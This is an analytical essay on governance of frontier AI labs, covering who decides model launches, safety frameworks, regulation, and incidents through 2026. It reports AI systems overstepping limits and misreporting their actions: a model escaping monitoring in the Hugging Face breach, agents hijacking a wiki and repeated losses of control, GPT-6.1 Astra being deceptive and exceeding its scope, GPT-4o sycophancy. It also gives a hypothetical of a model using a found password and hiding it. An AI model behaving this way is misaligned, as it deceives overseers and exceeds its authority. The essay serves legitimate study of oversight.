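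The two documents also have different procedures for changing their rules. The Safety Advisory Group, several senior managers and the executive leadership can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, but the legal department runs the process and helps determine which changes are necessary. OpenAI presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight, and publishes the reasons within 30 days. For the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and the chief executive or his designee decides. The same person can therefore decide both whether to launch a model and what rules govern the launch, unless the board intervenes.

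Control over the rules matters because whoever holds it can change what counts as an acceptable launch. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 revision, OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, the company had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The framework's wording is narrower, allowing OpenAI to lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival released such a system without comparable protections. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Experts could disagree about whether any of these conditions except the announcement had been met, and the final decision would again belong to the chief executive or his designee.

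According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems it was building. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but by the time it announced the rewrite, it already suspected that Astra was at that level. It had also committed to halting the development of any such model until it had specified suitable safeguards.

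Some of Astra's training and tests continued because they already met stricter new security standards, while many other jobs stayed paused until staff had upgraded their environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's public account doesn't identify who judged the new standards good enough for a model that might be Critical. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework, but its November post on managing risk still refers to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, so the 2025 division of powers is probably still in force.

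### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It has revised the policy often and argues that risk governance should be "iterative" (Anthropic, 2026).

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, made one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring that the company carried out the policy and for approving relevant training and deployment decisions. Internal teams assessed a model's abilities and safeguards, and other experts inside and outside the company could comment. The officer and the chief executive then decided together whether the evidence was good enough. Before acting on a decision to go ahead, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can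 choose a majority of its directors.

In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. He understood the models very well, but he was also one of the leaders responsible for building them, so he was not an independent inspector.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, made public risk reports a central part of the policy. In these reports, Anthropic explains why it has decided to continue developing and deploying its models. It assesses both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to what rivals' models already create. If the decision rests partly on the argument that the marginal risk is low, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI),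 a research organization.

Two bodies above the chief executive can thus veto a decision that management justifies by comparing the company with its rivals, a convenient argument that may be the most tempting one. If management concludes that the overall risk is acceptable without making that comparison, the special rule doesn't apply. The people who write the risk report can therefore influence who has to approve the decision, perhaps without meaning to.

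Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect since 8 July, also covers how outside reviewers for the risk reports are chosen and what information they can access.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned approval of response plans to corporate bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. A plan applied when a model reached an alert threshold, a warning level set below the dangerous ability itself. The AGI Safety Council also reviewed how well the company followed the framework. Because of the words "such as", one council, several or another body could approve a particular plan, so outsiders couldn't tell whose refusal would be final. A revision in September 2025 extended formal safety reviews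 to some large internal deployments, because a model that is very good at AI research could be dangerous before any launch.

Microsoft was clearer about the last step. Under its February 2025 framework, staff send the test results and a recommendation to deploy to the executives responsible for AI governance. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Those executives or their delegates make the final decision. Because the executives can delegate, as at OpenAI, the decision-maker could be much more junior than the document suggests.

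Under Meta's February 2025 framework, research and product teams assessed a model with help from specialist reviewers, and senior leaders made the decision. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, employees called "risk owners" were responsible for reducing particular risks, but xAI didn't specify whether they could block a launch that others wanted.

The table lists the roles in these published documents. "Not specified" means the company hasn't made the role clear in its framework, although it may well have an internal rule.

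| Company and version | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Evaluators and the Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | The board, and its safety committee for releases | The board committee, staff on request, and the public for major launches |
| Anthropic, May 2025, with the February 2026 rule on marginal risk | Internal teams | Internal and outside experts can comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, when the case rests partly on marginal risk | The board, the trust and the public |
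| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Evaluation teams | Not specified | One or more councils | Not specified | Government authorities, for some serious risks |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who test the model | Staff who prepare the case for deployment | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | Not specified | The public |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with specialist reviewers | Not specified | Senior leaders | Not specified | The public, through model documentation |
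| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners and other staff | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The public, and the authorities in an emergency |

In most rows, safety specialists assess or recommend and senior managers decide. Google DeepMind's councils may be an exception, depending on who sits on them and whether executives can overrule them. The Future of Life Institute couldn't establish either point when it examined the company in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's officer is a partial exception because the chief executive needed his agreement under the 2025 rules.

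### Training and internal use

The rules are less definite before a launch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally. It covers an internal system only if that system can act on its own and substantially advances what the most capable models can do. If forecasts suggest that a model still in development could pose a severe risk, OpenAI "will select an appropriate checkpoint" to assess. The framework doesn't specify who makes the forecasts or chooses the checkpoint.

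Some of OpenAI's rules apply before a launch. A model that reaches the High level in any tracked category must have strong security during development. If it reaches that level in cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. These requirements limit what any research manager can do, but they depend on somebody testing the model early enough to know its level.

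OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models deployed externally and, where the risk is that a model evades oversight, "in some cases internally". If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". The sentence does not name the approver, who could be the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or a research manager.

By November 2026, OpenAI had added a requirement that a model pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group's part in these reviews is optional, since OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee.

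Suppose a research director wants to move the researcher's model out of its sandbox so that staff can use it on the company's code. Someone has to review the plan. If that person consults the Safety Advisory Group, the researcher's objection has a good chance of reaching people outside the director's team. But the published rule says "may", which makes consulting the group optional, so the director's own staff might conduct the review without it and still comply. OpenAI may have internal rules that prevent this.

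The optional wording makes practical sense for small experiments. A company may run hundreds of them, and a committee of senior people that had to review each one would soon approve them without reading them. But the largest training run and the first internal use of a new model involve only a few decisions each year, so OpenAI could require the group's review for those and leave the small experiments to managers.

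The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much can depend on decisions made outside the launch process. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Either someone decided how much monitoring the model needed, or nobody considered the question. Help Net Security says only that "the company" later decided which suspended research jobs could resume.

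OpenAI assigns the decision more clearly when an alarm goes off, but even then it makes three teams, rather than one person, responsible for pausing the activity. This works only if each team knows it can act without the others.

### How complete are the frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. The governance criteria include whether each major risk has an owner, whether the company has a set procedure for deciding to go ahead, and whether someone independent challenges the decision.

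Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so the companies could have improved a good deal by copying one another. Few had stated a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or specified which abilities would make them pause development. Without such a threshold, whoever controls training decides both when to pause and what counts as a reason to pause.

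The scores measure only what companies wrote down. A company may ignore a detailed document, or have a careful chief scientist despite a vague one. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so its scores don't reflect the current documents. The study is still useful evidence on formal authority, because an employee can appeal to a written rule when her manager changes.

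### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a framework and describe the internal governance practices that ensure they follow it. They must also explain how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to launch a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how they manage the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. The act therefore covers internal deployment more directly than many company frameworks do, but it doesn't require a company to name the person who decides on launch or internal use.

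The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, requiring developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Later amendments replaced much of that text with requirements close to California's, and the act takes effect in January 2027. A person responsible for compliance could report every breach accurately and still have no authority to stop a launch that broke no rules.

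The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most specific about responsibility. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance in other ways.

A signatory can meet the Code's commitment on responsibility by assigning four jobs. A committee of the board, or a similar body, oversees the risk. Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, are responsible for managing it. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or product development. A fourth party, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the process works.

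OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of a fuller document that the company keeps under the Code. Its section on responsibility gives the first of these jobs to the Irish board but doesn't identify the executives who hold the others. The full document may name them, so European regulators could know who is responsible for a risk even if the researcher who discovered it doesn't.

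The Code requires the monitoring executive to be independent of research and product work, but it doesn't give that executive a veto. At a company that complied fully, the chief risk officer could agree with the alignment researcher in the launch meeting, record her objection and inform the board, and the chief executive could still release the model on the 14th.

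## Whether experts or accountable executives should decide

If the chief executive released the model on the 14th over the researcher's objection, he would break no published rule at most of these companies. Supporters of giving him this power usually argue that weighing a launch's risks against its benefits is not a technical question. They add that someone has to answer for the result, and that experts who decide without answering for it are accountable to nobody. People who want an expert veto reply that executives gain from launching, can't judge the evidence, and can pick the advice they prefer.

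### The case for the executive

Most launches bring benefits as well as risks. A model that finds security holes helps the people who repair them, and each week of delay leaves some holes open. But people handle some risks by setting a limit instead of weighing them against benefits each time. An engineer checks that a bridge design meets a safety limit, rather than weighing toll revenue against the chance of collapse, and the owner then compares the costs of the designs that pass. Safety frameworks use capability thresholds in much the same way. Choosing a threshold still requires weighing risks and benefits, but that can be done before any customer is waiting.

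Part of this weighing is technical. Suppose the chief executive will accept a 2% chance of a serious incident. If the researcher puts the chance at 5% and the evaluator puts it at 0.5%, the launch depends on whose estimate is closer to the truth, which is a technical question. Executives could set the limit and experts could judge whether the model is under it, but both will find it hard to keep to their own role. A researcher who thinks 2% is far too high may round her estimate up, and an executive who dislikes the estimate may raise the limit to 6% so the launch can go ahead.

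Even if safety researchers shouldn't decide how much risk strangers should bear, it doesn't follow that the chief executive should. The chief executive knows no better than the researchers how much risk is acceptable, and a board, a regulator or a legislature has at least as good a claim to set that limit.

An executive can answer for a bad launch by explaining it, losing their job or paying for the damage. The threat of these consequences encourages caution when the company can survive the mistake, but it weakens as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it has. It also discourages delay more than risk. Customers complain right away if a launch is postponed, whereas a model with hidden aims might do its damage two years later, under the executive's successor.

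A researcher with an unconditional veto would be biased towards blocking models, because people would blame her for passing one that did harm, but few would notice if she blocked one that was safe and useful. Critics have long said the same of drug regulators. Still, a company can make experts answer for their decisions, as structural engineers do when they risk their licences over the drawings they sign. Alignment researchers have no licence to lose, but a company could require them to give reasons for each veto and let the board remove anyone who misused it. Lack of accountability is therefore a good objection to an unreviewed veto, but a much weaker objection to letting experts decide at all.

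### The case for an expert veto

Executives gain from a launch because it can raise the value of their shares and improve their reputations, but many researchers own shares too, and a disaster would also hurt executives. Normalization of deviance may be a bigger problem than greed. It is the process by which breaking a safety norm comes to seem normal because people keep doing it and nothing terrible happens. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI companies.

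Engineers had recorded erosion in the seals of the shuttle's boosters for years, and each safe flight made it look more acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing. NASA had once expected proof that a launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. The presidential inquiry later heard that a Thiokol executive had told his head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. But whether a seal would hold in the cold was still an engineering question. Managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

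Vaughan concluded that the people who authorized the launch were competent and sincerely thought it safe, so better-intentioned managers might have made the same decision. Barkett and colleagues also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, which had one fatal crash in 2018 and another in 2019. Managers at the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had overruled their own engineers' concerns about how the agency certified the aircraft. The FAA doesn't sell aircraft, which suggests that people can give in to pressure to approve something even when they don't profit from it.

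Barkett and colleagues conclude that safety staff need the authority to delay or halt a deployment, and that managers under pressure to ship must not be able to override them. Their evidence supports this only moderately. They chose well-documented disasters, which can show how managers come to overrule good advice but not how often they rightly overrule bad advice. They admit that resignations by safety researchers and repeated rewrites of safety policies would fit an AI industry that is learning as well as one that is drifting. To tell which, they suggest checking whether companies change their policies after new safety findings or after competitive events, but they leave that to future work.

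Most executives can't judge the evidence, although some used to be researchers. But someone would still have to choose whether the researcher or the evaluator holds the veto. If the chief executive makes that choice beforehand, it still depends on someone who can't judge the evidence.

An executive can end up on a committee that advises him, as Sam Altman did at OpenAI. In May 2024, the company announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board, led by four directors including Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Weeks earlier, he had dismantled a team focused on AI safety, according to Fortune (2024). He left the committee that September, when it gained the power to delay launches.

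A busy executive naturally goes back to the adviser who explained things most clearly last time, without any cynical motive. But a veto won't help much if the executive chooses who holds it, so this habit is at least as good a reason as cynicism to have someone else make the appointment.

### An update that felt slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One of them rewarded the model partly according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Sycophancy here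 meant trying to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive acts.

The automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to it at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, though, and researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.

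OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said the launch was "the wrong call".

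Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. But OpenAI's account doesn't say that any tester asked for the launch to stop. The testers' doubts were also easy to set aside because, as the newsletter Interconnects points out, strange models are common, it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one, and the company had perhaps hundreds of other signals to check. Their unease was a poor reason to stop this update if they felt the same about most updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI hasn't published how often they did.

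A better reason for doubt was that the user trial, like the training, relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce a flattering model, and that model will score well in a trial based on their ratings. The trial was therefore a weak check for flattery, and a specialist in reward signals could have pointed that out.

OpenAI had misread technical evidence rather than knowingly accepted a risk in exchange for a benefit. The argument for executive authority gives no reason to think executives are better at reading such evidence. The company also did not identify an accountable executive in its account, writing only that "we" decided.

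Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the user trials look good. It didn't say who would decide whether a tester's unease was serious enough to block a launch.

### Between advice and an absolute veto

Companies can give safety experts more than an advisory role without letting them make the final decision. If experts only advise, a researcher states her objection and the chief executive does as he likes. This is fast and leaves one person responsible, but he can ignore her without consequence, and nobody outside the room has to know that she objected.

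Barkett and colleagues propose that companies record every safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it upwards by a route that bypasses managers under pressure to launch. In all three disasters they discuss (the third is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant), people had raised concerns through the proper channels, and their superiors had followed procedure in overruling them. A written answer might have helped with GPT-4o. To explain why "slightly off" didn't matter, somebody would first have had to ask the testers what they meant, and one of the researchers studying emotional reliance might have recognized the description. That would have taken perhaps a few days. But under this rule an executive can still answer with a stock paragraph and launch anyway.

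A company could also give experts a veto limited to technical findings, an approach with a long history in the United States Navy's nuclear reactor programme. The researcher could then block the launch by showing that the tests can't detect the fault she found, but not by arguing that a 2% risk is too high. This matches her power to her knowledge better than the other arrangements do. The limit is hard to enforce because "the model isn't safe enough" combines a finding with a view about acceptable risk. An impression doesn't count as a finding, so this veto probably wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update.

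If the board can lift the veto, the researcher's objection stops the launch until the chief executive persuades the directors to restart it. This is compatible with what Barkett and colleagues want, because they object to overrides by managers under pressure to ship, and directors are less directly exposed to that pressure. Directors also answer for the company as a whole. The researcher would have to present her objection to them herself, so that they didn't hear it only from executives. A board could hear a few such cases a year, but not one for every update to ChatGPT. This limitation is serious because one lesson OpenAI drew from April 2025 was that no launch is "small".

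For a major new model, it is probably most defensible to give a veto to a technical expert whom the chief executive can neither appoint nor dismiss, and to let the board override it with written reasons. Experts then judge the evidence, while the board, which is accountable for the company, decides how much risk is acceptable. For routine updates, a company may be able to manage no more than a written response to the experts' objections.

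The burden of proof may matter more than any of this. Barkett and colleagues want a model to advance to the next stage of release only when there is positive evidence that it is safe. If the researcher must instead prove danger before she can use her veto, she may be in the same position as the Thiokol engineers.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that researchers testing the model had found it more deceptive than its predecessor. It also sometimes misreported what it had done, and tried to use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. The model had improved in some ways, such as being less inclined to give up when a task became hard.

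Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what it had done. Jain also said safety and alignment involve a trade-off. The two results may be connected, since a model that refuses to give up could be more likely to go beyond its instructions.

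OpenAI has not said publicly who made the decision. Jain may have been the chief executive's designee, recommended the cancellation, or only explained it to the press. The safety staff may have had a veto in practice, or the executives may have agreed with them from the start. Altman had backed calls for slower development earlier that month, so he had a public position to uphold.

The evidence was also easier to act on than the testers' unease had been in 2025. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, although the original report didn't identify them. Months of public incidents had also made a bad launch more embarrassing. Companies rarely give up a planned release on safety grounds, so the episode is valuable evidence that OpenAI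 can, but it doesn't show what happens when safety staff want to stop a model that the executives want to launch.

Knowing when OpenAI set the passing score would also help. If it set the score before the tests, the result came close to a technical veto, whoever signed the decision. If it set the score after seeing the results, somebody was weighing risk against benefit.

### What answering for it means in practice

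On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled the public about its monitoring and test environments. It attributes the attack to a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators the details. No court has ruled on these allegations.

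OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the behaviour and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports that he cited stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

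The state has sued only OpenAI over these incidents, but other companies face similar claims. Three other groups joined Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which also names Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies and relies on the same California law. Pusateri's point may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its rivals. It may also help the state, because a danger that every laboratory has identified is easier to foresee.

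California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from unlawful ones. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would together owe $400,000, which would hardly influence a launch decision. A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of customers the company misled, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost it much more. But any money would come from the company, and so from its shareholders, who may include employees who had objected.

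Bonta told a press conference that the people who create and operate these machines must accept responsibility for their actions, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). Yet his suit names no individuals as defendants, only the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 placeholders for parties the state may identify later. In a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable. That suit makes the allegation, also untested, that he and the company disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

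Legal accountability is slow, too. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack, and by then the company had made several major decisions about training and launches, including shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The state also has a financial interest in the industry's success. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus.

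The claim that executives should decide because they answer for the result is only partly true at present. They may well lose money or their jobs after a serious failure, but a court is more likely to hold the company liable than the person who approved the launch. Written answers to objections would also help here, because they would record who overruled whom and why. The California complaint already quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. An executive who expects his answers to appear in the next complaint may write them more carefully, or he may stop asking for objections in writing.

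## Disputes over which staff a safety question belongs to

An executive who wants objections in writing still has to choose who reviews each one, and that choice can decide the outcome before anyone weighs the evidence. Suppose he sends the alignment researcher's records to the security team. The team checks whether the model accessed anything it shouldn't have, finds that it didn't, and closes the case. But the researcher was worried about why the model acted as it did, which nobody on that team studies.

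A group has jurisdiction over a type of problem when others recognize its claim to define and solve it. Sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) uses this idea to explain how doctors, lawyers and other professions compete for work. On his account, professionals diagnose a problem, reason about what to do, and treat it. The diagnosis matters most when groups compete, because it determines whose treatment applies. Heavy drinking, for instance, has at various times been considered a sin, a crime and an illness, which made it work for the clergy, the police and doctors respectively. A profession's academic knowledge helps it argue that a new problem is of a kind it already handles.

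Professional groups press their claims to jurisdiction in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), a blog post on Abbott's theory, explains that established professions have associations that oversee education and practice through their power to license. No law gives alignment researchers the sole right to judge whether a model has hidden aims. They have only the jurisdiction their employer recognizes, and the employer can take it back by reorganizing a department. Abbott also described settlements that fall short of full control, such as one in which a group may only advise on another's work, which is roughly the position of most safety staff at AI companies.

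The theory fits a company imperfectly because departments share a boss who can end a dispute with an order. But the boss also needs a diagnosis of the problem, and usually gets it from one of the departments.

### One finding, four labels

Suppose a company asks its new model to repair a broken program. The model finds an employee's password in an old log, uses it to open a database it had no permission to read, and repairs the program. Its report doesn't mention the database. Everyone accepts these facts, but they could classify the incident in four ways.

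| Label | What went wrong | Who takes the case | Likely remedy | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security bug | A working password was lying in a log | Security engineers | Change the password and tighten permissions | Probably none |
| Alignment failure | The model exceeded its permission and left this out of its report | Alignment researchers | Look for the cause in training and test for similar behaviour | Possibly weeks of delay |
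| Product defect | Customers would get a tool that oversteps its instructions | Product staff | Make the model ask before it uses a password | A short delay, or a repair after the launch |
| Communications matter | Customers or reporters may find out | Communications and legal staff | Decide what to disclose, and when | None, unless disclosure is embarrassing |

All four descriptions are true. An executive with a launch on the 14th may like the security label because engineers can change a password in a minute and prove that the old one no longer works, but the model may still use the next password it finds. Under the alignment label, researchers could spend a month studying the model's motives while the password stays in the log, where a person could steal it. A company could avoid both mistakes by assigning the case to both security and alignment staff and closing it only when both have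 finished.

Outsiders have also labelled the Hugging Face break-in differently. In a letter published in September, Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had made "significant security errors" (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Eight weeks later he led a letter from twenty House Democrats, which said the incidents "appear to stem from alignment issues with your models" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Casar may have learned more in between, and the two diagnoses are compatible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, blamed both very bad security and sloppy training. But diagnosing a security problem puts the company's security chief in charge of the remedy, while diagnosing an alignment problem puts its research leaders in charge.

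Treating a safety finding as a communications matter can keep it from outside experts entirely. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, but disclosed it only after independent researchers had. The company has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards.

Product and policy staff can also dispute who should decide a safety question. For example, product staff might want a new model to greet returning users warmly and ask about yesterday's troubles. In trials, users return more often. Product staff take this as evidence that users like the feature, while policy staff see a possible symptom of emotional dependence, which the company has promised not to encourage. The head of product decides on features, but the policy team has a claim to the decision if the greeting might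 break that promise. The person who knows most about lonely users may be a psychologist on neither team, so the company can settle which team decides and still defer to the wrong people.

### The warnings about monitoring

In a New York Times article that DT Next republished, two OpenAI employees say they emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to warn that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives cited the release dates, and the employees say no additional security protocols followed.

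The executives had answered a question about monitoring by talking about the schedule. They are the experts on the schedule, so this also made the question theirs to decide. They may have believed the models couldn't do much harm, and OpenAI's chief scientist has since said the company underestimated the model that escaped. But that belief was a technical judgement, and nothing in the reported reply suggests the executives had asked anyone qualified to make it.

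It is also unclear who was responsible for the monitoring. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which five people familiar with the matter claimed that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. If that is right, researchers controlled the tools and security staff protected the network, but possibly neither group was responsible for watching a model inside a test. OpenAI says it periodically checks the security of its internal tools.

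OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company was committed to safety and took any security report seriously. He said it has internal channels for raising safety issues and had slowed some AI development while it strengthened security in research and testing. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. His statements don't contradict the two employees' account. They had already reached top executives, so a better channel might not have helped them.

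The Times saw the messages, which makes its story much stronger than one based on memory. The newspaper discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article paraphrases the emails instead of quoting them, so readers can't tell how specific the warning was. A general complaint about insufficient monitoring would be weaker evidence that the employees foresaw the problem than a message naming the test that later went wrong. People outside the company also can't tell whether the monitoring these employees wanted would have caught the agents in time.

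Outsiders who reported flaws to OpenAI also had trouble reaching the right staff. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, used the company's official programme to report a bug that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. The report languished and reached the right engineers only after he wrote to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who responded well. Relying on personal contacts in this way disadvantages people who have none at OpenAI.

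In August OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers who look after its live systems to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Thibault Sottiaux, an executive involved in product development, coordinates the work. The move added many people to security, but it is less clear whether it made security independent of the release dates.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI once had a team, called Superalignment, that was responsible for working out how to keep AI systems more intelligent than people under control. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In December 2023 the team reported its first results, a method that might help people supervise such systems. The team had its own problem to work on, the start of a method and a budget, and so had about as much jurisdiction as any AI company has publicly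 given its safety researchers.

Leike's team depended on other people's decisions for its budget. When he resigned in May 2024, he complained that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then closed the team and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

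With integration, an alignment researcher works alongside the people choosing a model's rewards and can object months before a launch meeting. But she then reports to a manager who has a model to finish, and no senior person is responsible for asking what happened to the promised computing power. Transformer counted eight recent departures among staff known for their concern about safety. Most of the public evidence about how integration turned out comes from people who left, and those who stayed might describe the change differently.

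OpenAI had already dismissed two members of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what information. Aschenbrenner was an alignment researcher, but in 2023 he had raised a security question in an internal warning that the Chinese authorities might gain access to OpenAI's technology. He has claimed that the company used the leak as a pretext to punish him for taking his concerns to the board. thezvi finds the claim credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but it remains one side's account.

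AI ethics workers at technology companies described similar weaknesses in interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues. They mostly had to persuade product teams because they couldn't instruct them. Ethics was given lower priority than launch dates, its benefits were hard to express in the metrics that earned people promotions, and frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships they needed to persuade others. These interviews can't show how often the product teams were right to refuse, but they suggest that the Superalignment team's troubles were not unique to OpenAI.

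### Three dismissals in 2026

By October 2026, OpenAI and the three safety researchers it had just dismissed agreed, at least in their stated positions, on the technical question they had been working on. In 2025, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led a paper arguing that companies should preserve the monitorability of their models' written reasoning. Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down.

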